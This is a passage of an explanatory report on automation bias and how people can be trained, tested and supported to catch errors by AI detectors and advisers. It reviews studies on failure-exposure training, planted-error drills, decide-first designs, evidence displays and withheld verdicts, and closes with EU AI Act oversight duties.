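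Programming skill seemed to help more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Among the Estonian pupils solving maths puzzles, too, knowing the tool did not make up for being weak at the task.

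Participants improved after they saw how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They recognised the defects more often but were no more likely to do extra checks. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When the agent's code had visibly failed on the task just before, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11, though that figure comes from only six people. In the Berlin experiment with the simulated space capsule, by contrast, students who saw one early mistake kept checking thoroughly for two hours.

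## Training that keeps people able to catch errors

The Berlin students stayed cautious after one early mistake, which is an argument for failure exposure, or letting trainees see a tool's errors during practice. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested failure exposure on a similar simulated space capsule. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one from the analysis for not following the instructions.

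The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they practised with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke and named the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly, while for the rest it raised no alarm for two of the ten. Students recorded every fault they found and received feedback on their records after each 20-minute block, so the aid's misses were hard to overlook.

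In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the 10th and 13th of 14 faults.

| | Students who were only warned | Students who also met misses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Each group had only about ten people (18% is two students), but the gap at the first miss is too large to be due to chance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which fits the results of the students who practised with a flawless aid. The other students practised for just as long, but with an aid that sometimes failed.

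The gap closed at the second miss because the students who had only been warned improved. They apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the others had learned from the training. Exposing people to failures in training therefore looks less valuable than the results at the first miss suggest, at least in jobs where people find out about their misses. An unnoticed fault in the capsule eventually drives the readings far out of range, but a picture editor who never hears about a published fake can't learn from it.

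The training did not help students catch a different kind of error, a wrong diagnosis. On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but misdiagnosed the problem, and 74% of the students accepted its diagnosis, with almost equal numbers from the two groups. The misled students had opened an average of 49% of the readings needed to verify the aid's earlier diagnoses, compared with 89% for those who rejected the wrong one. About a fifth of the misled students followed the aid even though they had opened every reading that could have exposed the error.

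### Each kind of error needs its own practice

Bahner and colleagues also describe a companion experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice, and the pattern of results was nearly reversed. Students who had met wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly than those who had only heard a warning. But they did not look around more while the aid reported that all was well, so losing confidence in its diagnoses had not made them doubt those reports.

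Bahner and colleagues consider this a good sign because people can distrust the part of a tool that fails without distrusting the rest. But a trainer then has to cover every part. For an AI detector, that includes at least false flags and misses, as well as misplaced marks if the software marks suspicious regions.

Ordinary cases like those in the worked example include many false flags but hardly any misses. A course built from last month's cases would therefore teach people to doubt the tool's flags but not its clearances.

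Adding misses to the practice set fixes that but can make trainees too suspicious. Suppose a trainer makes a fifth of the cleared practice items fake, about 93 times the real share. If an odd-looking hand is ten times as likely in a fake, as assumed earlier, a trainee who expects the practice rate at work will think a cleared picture with such a hand is 71% likely to be fake. The real figure is 2%. The Berlin students didn't face this problem, because they could use the readings to check whether the aid was right, and an overly suspicious student lost only time. Someone judging a photograph by eye has no such readings. The trainer should therefore state the real error rate and finish the course with a realistic mix of cases, including many correct clearances.

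It isn't clear how many failures a course needs. A few may be enough, since Reichenbach and colleagues also found that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than its successes, and too many can put people off the tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work with a diagram generator that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used it less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This eases the earlier concern that a lesson full of absurd mistakes would cause excessive distrust, although making a diagram is quite different from deciding whether a photograph is genuine.

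### Teaching people where a tool goes wrong

Training that shows people a tool's mistakes mainly teaches them to check its verdicts more. If they could also learn which items the tool gets wrong, they could check only those.

A detailed tutorial on a tool doesn't necessarily teach people to catch its errors. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried to teach people the patterns that a classifier had found in fake hotel reviews. Half of the reviews in the study were fakes, written by people who had never stayed at the Chicago hotels they described. The classifier labelled about 86% of the reviews correctly. It treated "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, since people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. In one version of the tutorial, participants judged ten reviews, and after each they saw the right answer, the classifier's answer and the words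 that had influenced it.

In the first experiment, 480 online participants judged new reviews without the classifier. Those who had taken a tutorial got about 60% right. Participants did better with any of the five versions of the tutorial than with no training, but the difference was significant for only two versions. Another 480 people took a tutorial and then judged reviews, most of them with some live help from the classifier. The more useful kinds of help raised accuracy to about 70%, still far below what the classifier achieved alone.

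None of this taught people when to overrule the classifier, because it had classified all ten practice reviews correctly. The lack of errors wasn't deliberate. The reviews came from the classifier's training data, on which it was so accurate that a set of ten could easily contain none. A company that builds a tutorial from a detector's training data could make the same mistake.

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) taught online workers directly about an AI's weak spots. The workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could press a button to let the AI answer for them. The simulated AI was always right about some topics and always wrong about others. In each of nine lessons, workers answered a question, learned whether they and the AI were right, saw two contrasting examples and wrote down a rule about when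 to use the AI.

The table shows how closely the workers' test answers matched the correct ones, scored out of 100. Each group had 50 people.

| | Taught | Untaught |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions they answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

The overall scores are almost the same. Taught workers got better at recognising when to answer for themselves, but they also left the AI more questions that it got wrong. The comparison puts the taught workers at a disadvantage, though, because untaught workers could see the AI's answer before pressing the button and taught workers could not. Some untaught workers may have pressed it simply because they agreed with the answer on the screen.

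Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote down the right rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or unrelated to the topic. Workers who wrote the right rules scored 62.8, and the rest scored 53.5. More attentive workers may have done better on both the lessons and the test, so correct rules may not explain the whole difference.

For their next experiment, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues wrote the rules for the trainees (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, 2023). Their software searched for groups of similar items on which people had made poor choices about using the AI, and a language model described each group. Trainees practised on an example from each group, learned the answer, and then read the group's description and how accurate people and the AI each were on it. They then repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

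The task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. People and the AI were each right about 79% of the time alone. With the AI's help, people got 77.2% right without the lessons and 82.6% with them. Those who took the lessons also pressed the "use AI" button more often (25.5% of the time versus 16.5%) and decided faster. Training that makes people rely on a tool more is therefore not always harmful. These averages don't show how often people accepted wrong answers or rejected correct ones, but the rise in accuracy suggests that much of the extra reliance was justified.

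The same method failed on exam questions in subjects such as sociology and statistics. Participants who had help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them.

### Why the lessons failed on exam questions

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) offers two explanations, one of which is that the automatic descriptions were poor. The researchers tested the same software on collections of questions where they already knew the model's weak subjects, and its descriptions matched those subjects only moderately well. Giving a language model the list of wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better.

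The other explanation is that accuracy was the wrong measure. A person can know that the model is bad at a question and still be unable to answer it correctly, as happened with the Estonian pupils who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers and then chose other wrong ones. In the exam experiment, people working alone got only 52.8% right.

Stringham and colleagues reused the earlier questions and descriptions but asked participants only whether they would use the model for each question. The 20 participants were mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. After the lesson, 18 of them were better at predicting the model's failures. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit.

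This is encouraging but weak evidence. Everyone took the lesson and answered the same 20 questions before and after it, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions twice. The losses matter for detectors too, because an editor who learns that a tool fails on heavily compressed photographs may start to doubt its verdicts on anything that looks blurred.

### Which weak spots are worth teaching

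Stringham and colleagues use two quantities to decide whether a pattern in a tool's errors deserves a lesson:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all of the tool's errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct answers that fit the pattern

A lesson with high coverage addresses many of the tool's errors, and if it also has a high error ratio, people who follow it won't reject many correct answers. The researchers looked for patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5, where the tool is wrong at least one time in three, but they note that a hospital might want to teach patterns with a much lower ratio.

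Both numbers depend heavily on how the trainer words the lesson. In the earlier version of the worked example, a fifth of the pictures are heavily compressed, and they produce 80% of the false flags.

| What the trainer tells people to doubt | Errors that fit | Correct verdicts that fit | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any verdict on a heavily compressed picture | 396 | 1,604 | 78% | 0.25 |
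| A flag on a heavily compressed picture | 392 | 36 | 77% | 10.9 |

Adding the word "flag" barely reduces coverage and prevents needless doubt about 1,568 correct clearances. Without that word, the lesson would fail the researchers' own test.

Lessons of this kind may become less useful as tools improve. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills on which GPT-3.5 passed the threshold, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a newer model, passed it on only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A trainer would have less to teach about the newer model, and people would need some other way to catch the remaining 89% of its errors. Other groupings of the problems might reveal more patterns, but each new version of the tool would require another search.

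### Learning to judge without the tool

Some courses leave out the detector and try to improve people's own judgement. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short lessons on recognising AI-generated images. They published their analysis plan in advance, recruited 1,200 people in the United States, and later repeated the experiment with another 600.

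One group read tips about typical errors, such as merged fingers, impossible shadows and unreadable text. A second group saw the same tips with an example image for each, and a third had to find the errors in those images in a timed game. A fourth group judged ten images and learned after each whether it was real or fake, without any explanation. The last group read how image generators work. Everyone then judged 15 new images, ten of them fake, and the researchers invited them back two weeks later to judge 15 more.

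| Lesson | Fakes recognised the same day | Two weeks later | Same day, repeat experiment | Two weeks later, repeat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 63.5% | 68.5% | 68.9% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 68.1% | 79.8% | 75.8% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 68.4% | 81.1% | 77.5% |
| Game | 65.7% | 61.5% | 77.7% | 75.1% |
| Ten images with feedback | 60.0% | 63.6% | 69.2% | 74.9% |
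| How generators work | 64.5% | 64.0% | 71.8% | 69.3% |

Both kinds of tips helped significantly on the same day in both experiments. After two weeks, only the tips with example images still helped significantly, and only in the repeat experiment. A yearly course would therefore probably not be enough.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more suspicious of real photographs, but the evidence for this is less certain than it sounds. In the first experiment, people who had seen the example images recognised 80% of the real photographs, compared with 84% of people who had no lesson. The difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with a true loss of up to about 9 percentage points. In the repeat experiment, this lesson made practically no difference, but the game lowered recognition of real photographs from 83% to 75%.

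These small losses matter a lot when fakes are rare. If people judged all 10,000 items in the worked example by eye, a 13-point gain in accuracy on fakes would catch 26 more of them, but a 4-point loss on genuine items would add about 390 false accusations. Two-thirds of the images in the experiment were fake, so the lesson looks much better there than it would in an ordinary inbox.

The lessons transferred to images that participants had not studied. They may not transfer to images from newer generators, because the tips describe visible flaws that generator companies have good reason to remove. Geissler and colleagues point out that their example images were not fully photorealistic.

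Ten images with feedback may have been too few. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 online workers judge 40 videos, half of them fake, and told them the right answer after each one. The workers then judged the same 40 videos in a new order. Afterwards, they repeated the whole procedure with 40 videos from a different collection.

Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on the first collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the second. Participants mistook fewer fakes for real videos and mislabelled real ones as fake about as often as before. But they had already seen the answer for every video, so anyone who remembered them all would have scored 100%. Participants corrected only about half of their earlier mistakes and changed about a fifth of their correct judgements to wrong ones.

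The second round included no new videos, so the experiment can't show that anyone learned to recognise deepfakes in general. It also had no group that watched the videos twice without feedback. Participants rated their confidence at about 77%, roughly 12 points above their accuracy. A course that only tells people whether they were right or wrong could leave them similarly overconfident.

In both studies, feedback told people whether an item was fake but not how to tell. The tips with example images explained how, and they worked better. A trainer who uses a detector's past errors as practice cases could do the same by showing the detail or outside evidence that exposed each error. But neither study showed people a detector's verdict. People who are better at spotting fakes may still defer to a wrong verdict, as experienced radiologists sometimes did.

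### Planting known cases in real work

Because the effects of a lesson fade, some employers build practice into the job itself. Airport security officers search X-ray images of baggage for bombs, guns and knives, which rarely appear. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that many airports use to give officers practice. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, a method called *threat image projection*. Many countries require it by law.

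The method gives officers practice, because they see threats far more often than they otherwise would. It also measures their performance, because the system projects the weapons itself and can record who misses them. Airports use the results to identify officers who don't detect enough threats.

An organisation that uses an AI detector could plant items on which the detector's verdict is wrong. This would be a form of the "reliance drills" that Bengio and colleagues list as a possible remedy. Planting fakes that the detector flags correctly would not work, because a reviewer could catch them all by agreeing with the detector.

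A detector's real errors make better training examples than errors created by reversing its verdict on any item. Reversal produces errors the detector would never make, such as clearing a picture of seven-fingered hands, and reviewers who catch those may still miss the real ones. But real errors are harder to collect. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, a trainer has to run about 1,000 known fakes through it to get 100 misses. If it catches 99%, the trainer needs about 10,000.

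The queue should also include items whose verdicts are known to be correct. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by overruling every verdict.

### How many planted errors are enough

As the worked example showed, a catch rate measured on only 20 errors is very uncertain. The usual approximate margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ number of planted errors).

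| Planted errors | Margin at a 50% catch rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 points | 28% to 72% |
| 50 | 14 points | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 10 points | 40% to 60% |

Twenty planted errors are enough to identify a reviewer who accepts almost everything, but too few to fairly rank two colleagues who catch 45% and 60% of them. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many planted errors.

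Measuring improvement takes even more planted errors, because the results before and after a course are both uncertain. With 100 planted errors each time, the margin of error for the change is about 14 percentage points. An organisation would need about 190 each time to detect a 10-point improvement, and even then it would miss a real improvement of that size about half the time. Twenty would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one Bahner and colleagues found at the first missed fault. Misses and false flags need separate samples, because practice with one kind of error did not protect the Berlin students against the other.

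A whole team is easier to measure. If ten reviewers each see a different set of 20 planted errors, the 200 results give a margin of about 7 points for the team's average, as long as the reviewers don't differ too much from one another. If all ten see the same 20 errors, the average could depend heavily on whether those errors happened to be easy to catch.

### What planted errors cost

Adding fakes takes little extra time if people already review every item. In the worked example, adding 100 fakes to the 9,330 cleared items increases the work by about 1% and raises the share of fakes from 0.2% to 1.3%. That alone might help, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. As an invented example, if a reviewer's catch rate rose from 30% to 50%, the reviewer would find 4 more of the 20 fakes that were already there. But a more suspicious reviewer would also wrongly accuse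 more genuine items, and one more in every thousand would add about 9 false accusations.

If people normally skip the items the tool has cleared, using planted items takes much more work, because people would have to review thousands of cleared items for the planted ones to blend in.

Planted cases can also do harm if nobody removes them in time. An airport can reveal that a weapon on the screen was planted before anyone searches the passenger. A newspaper would have to withdraw a planted picture before an editor published it, and a hospital would have to keep a planted scan out of a patient's record. A school could hardly submit a false essay under a real student's name. It could give teachers anonymous practice essays instead, but the teachers would know that no student's future depended on their answer.

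The measurement fails if people learn to recognise the planted items. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, because of visual artefacts or an implausible scenario, and that this could make the method less effective. An officer could learn to spot the artefacts and score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Newsroom staff might similarly recognise a planted photograph because its file data is missing or because they remember the event it shows.

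If a reviewer recognises 30% of the planted errors by a giveaway and catches half of the rest by checking the work, the measured catch rate will be 65% instead of 50%. Planting more errors of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. A better safeguard is to ask a few people to guess which items in a mixed set contain planted errors. If they guess better than chance, the planted errors need revising. It also helps to use each planted error only once per reviewer.

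When a reviewer misses a planted error, even a perfectly disguised one, the organisation can't tell from the miss alone whether the reviewer deferred to the detector or lacked the skill to catch the error. Reviewers who defer need practice with the tool's errors, while those who lack the skill need practice judging without the tool. To choose the right training, the organisation needs to know what reviewers thought before they saw the verdict.

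## Changing when and how the verdict is shown

Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the verdict shows what they thought without it. This can help an organisation choose the right training, and it might also protect the judgement itself. A working procedure applies to every case, so reviewers don't have to remember a lesson when they need it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research on medical diagnosis in which measures that interrupted doctors at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about errors in reasoning. Psychologists call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*.

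### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these measures on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, participants decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these designs with two in which the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

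| | No AI | Suggestion visible at once | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to about 67%. At those rates, the forcing designs would raise overall accuracy only if the tool were wrong in more than about a fifth of cases.

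The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is better than a short wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64) but liked them only slightly less (3.62 compared with 3.78, a difference that could be chance). Across all the designs, when the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The researchers did not report how long each design took, but a 30-second wait per item would add about 83 hours for the 10,000 items in the worked example.

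People can also abandon a judgement they have already made. In Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), *Engaging with AI*, 108 people answered questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they changed 94 of their 203 correct answers (46%) to wrong ones. When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%). Nobody saw the suggestion first, so the experiment doesn't compare the two orders.

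### When doctors see the AI's view first

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the order directly in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They had 153 primary care doctors and 623 members of the public diagnose skin conditions from photographs. In half of the experimental conditions, people judged each photograph before seeing the AI's answer. In the other half, they saw the answer with the photograph, then reconsidered with the answer hidden.

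The researchers called participants "deferential" if they got no case right when the AI was wrong. Among the public, showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not significant after adjustment. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19.0 points, in the group whose AI came with an explanation written by a language model. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's DBMI, the department that led the study, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first.

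The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Each participant saw only two or three AI errors, and doctors working without AI put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. A doctor who would have got those cases wrong anyway still counts as deferential. The low starting point also weakens the paper's finding that wrong AI answers barely affected doctors' accuracy, because their accuracy could not have fallen much.

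Asking reviewers to judge items before they see the tool's verdict can still be useful where they have real skill, but not if they are shown only flagged items, because then they already know the verdict. In the worked example, an organisation could mix the 670 flagged items with 670 randomly chosen cleared ones. At a minute per first judgement, this would take about 22 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 10,000 items.

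### Evidence instead of a verdict

A tool can also help people without giving them a verdict. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and labelled a sentence accurate or inaccurate. Online raters then checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with different groups seeing different parts of the fact-checker's output.

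The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. The AI judged only 60% of these correctly, while raters working alone judged 69.3% correctly. Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or label, judged 73.3% correctly. When the AI's hidden label was correct, the evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the label was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

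Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and label were more accurate when the AI was right, at 86%, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the label with a confidence figure also led to overreliance. Showing the label alone lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not significantly. Search results without selected quotations neither helped nor harmed accuracy.

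The skin experiment found a similar pattern among members of the public. A written explanation from a language model raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. With only a prediction and a confidence figure, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. Accuracy also fell with pictures when the AI was wrong, by 15.3 points with a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the AI and by 17.0 points with similar images.

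Being able to check the material probably matters more than getting an explanation from the tool. A quotation from a reliable website is evidence even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. A heatmap shows which areas a detector flagged, but not whether it was right to flag them. For a picture editor, the closest equivalent to a quotation might be an earlier copy of the photograph that the tool found online.

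The benefit of showing evidence may not last. When Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped significantly on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the AI's full output now made raters significantly worse overall. An organisation that tests a display on beginners could choose one that worsens the performance of the same people once they have experience.

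### A verdict with its sources

Some tools show both a verdict and the evidence for it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 66 law students checked debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements after 80 minutes of training. The researchers randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that judged whether each requirement was met and linked its explanation to passages in the court files. Average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant, at about 94%, and students spent 26% less time on each requirement.

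The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching several documents for a particular fact. Errors about the balance of the debt, for example, fell by 62%. Citations are most useful for this kind of task because checking a date on a highlighted page is much quicker than finding it.

The assistant seemed to reduce both missed defects and false alarms, but the evidence on missed defects is limited. In 11 reviews of cases that the court should have rejected outright, students rejected the case 8 times without the assistant and 9 times with it. In 18 reviews of cases that claimed too much money, they caught the problem 11 times without it and 17 times with it. They also rejected fewer valid cases with the assistant.

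No group saw the assistant's verdicts without citations, so the experiment can't show that the citations caused the improvement. The assistant was also more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, so students could have improved just by following it. It cited court files that the students could read for themselves, whereas many image detectors have nothing comparable to cite.

### A traffic light for the verdict

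Another approach still shows the verdict but warns people when it looks unreliable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

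In the first trial of AI-trained physicians, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so a gain of 7.6 would be substantial. But the reminder and the traffic light always appeared together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because the reminder described ChatGPT's ordinary performance, which was a poor guide to recommendations with errors in half of the cases.

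The traffic light was itself a machine verdict, the average rating of three language models from different families, so physicians may have deferred to those models instead of thinking harder about ChatGPT's advice. Deferring would help when the models were right, but if they shared ChatGPT's mistake, a green light would support a wrong recommendation. The published result combines all six cases and doesn't show how physicians performed when the light was wrong.

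Suppose a reviewer normally catches half of the 510 wrong verdicts in the worked example, or 255. With a warning light, the reviewer catches 70% of the wrong verdicts that get a red light but only 10% of those that get a green one. If the light turns red for 80% of the wrong verdicts, the reviewer catches 296. If it turns red for only 40%, the reviewer catches 173, fewer than without the light. These percentages are invented, but with these catch rates the light helps only if it turns red for more than two-thirds of the wrong verdicts.

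Planted errors may make such a light look better than it would be in practice. Other models may easily recognise a mistake that researchers inserted, but they are more likely to share the mistakes ChatGPT makes itself. A fairer test would use ChatGPT's real errors, report results separately for correct and incorrect lights, and count how often a red light leads people to reject correct advice.

### Withholding doubtful verdicts

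A tool can withhold a verdict that is likely to be wrong and leave the decision to the person. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these or none. An AI gave a separate prediction for each condition, and clinicians decided which treatments to give.

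Every clinician handled three cases alone and then six with AI. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see every prediction. For the others, a message that the model was deferring to them replaced any prediction the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. The results below cover only the marked predictions, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | Clinicians alone | Prediction visible | Prediction withheld |
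|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who were treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who were not treated for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment. But clinicians missed conditions as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more often than when they worked alone. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction to mean the condition was absent, even though everyone in this group had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was healthy. Other clinicians may have focused on the conditions for which the AI gave a prediction.

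Missed conditions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a clinical decision tool and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that practice with withheld verdicts might help, but experienced users were also more likely to be older and to be physicians. Every clinician did the unaided cases first, so tiredness could also explain some of the difference between working alone and working with AI.

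The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by looking up the true diagnoses. A real tool has to rely on its own confidence, which can be high even when the tool is wrong. The fact-checker in the Google DeepMind study made about 236 errors on 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of them were among the 280 low-confidence sentences. If people had reviewed only those 280, they would not have seen the other 125 or so errors.

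Even so, dividing the work this way improved accuracy. When the AI decided the high-confidence sentences and a majority vote of several unaided raters decided the rest, accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. It was 91.3% when the raters had evidence to help them, though some of that improvement may have come from practice, because the researchers ran the assisted round later.

These results complicate the earlier suggestion that a video detector should return no verdict on heavily compressed clips. No verdict is probably better than a guess, but reviewers may take it as a sign that the clip is genuine. A message such as "Not analysed: check the source" would be clearer than a blank space or a grey label. The organisation should also test how many fakes reviewers miss among clips without a verdict.

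### How the arrangements compare

The studies used different tasks, people and comparison groups, so their percentages can't be used to rank the arrangements. They do show which kind of error each study measured.

| Arrangement | Compared with | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first, wait or click (Buçinca and colleagues) | Suggestion visible at once | People followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64% | Accuracy fell by about 5 points, judging by the averages |
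| Judge before seeing the AI's answer (Xu and colleagues) | AI's answer first | Fewer people got every such case wrong, in most groups | No separate result; final accuracy about the same |
| Evidence without a label (Jain and colleagues) | No AI | No significant change | Accuracy rose by 8 points |
| Verdict with citations (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*) | No AI | People caught most errors but followed some | People accepted most correct advice |
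| Reminder and traffic light (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*) | Same advice without them | No separate result; overall score rose by 7.6 points | No separate result |
| Withheld predictions (Jabbour and colleagues) | All predictions visible | Less unnecessary treatment, but as many missed conditions | Not part of the main analysis |

Showing evidence without a label produced the best results on both kinds of error, but only for fact-checking, and only until the raters improved. A newsroom could combine these arrangements by having editors judge a picture first, then see the evidence, and finally see the verdict. None of these experiments tested that sequence, and it would take longer than any single step.

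The choice also depends on which mistake does more harm. Withholding doubtful verdicts could suit a school that mainly wants to avoid false accusations. It would be riskier in a cancer clinic, where a missed case can be fatal.

### Making people answerable for accuracy

People may check more carefully if they have to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The participants were not professionals, and the task was a simulation.

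An experiment with airline pilots was less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that accountability imposed by the researchers made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But those pilots may have been more careful to begin with, so an employer can't assume that a new policy would produce the same attitude.

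How readily reviewers accept a verdict also depends on what they are held accountable for. An employer who counts only closed cases rewards speed, and the quickest way to close a case is to accept the verdict. Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to accept verdicts, because someone who accepts a wrong one can point to the tool, while someone who overrules a correct one has to take the blame personally. If wrongly overruling a verdict brings four times as much blame as wrongly accepting one, a reviewer who wants to avoid blame will accept any verdict that seems less than 80% likely to be wrong. More training in spotting errors would not change that threshold. The employer would have to measure both kinds of mistake, for example with planted cases, and treat each according to the harm it causes.

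### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case.

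Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The separation may matter, because a second crew member working alongside the first did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator.

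These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act and changed its schedule. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new schedule covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 26. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices.

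Not every detector is a high-risk system. Annex III includes AI that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests and AI that helps police evaluate the reliability of evidence, but a newsroom's image detector does not obviously fit any of the annex's categories.

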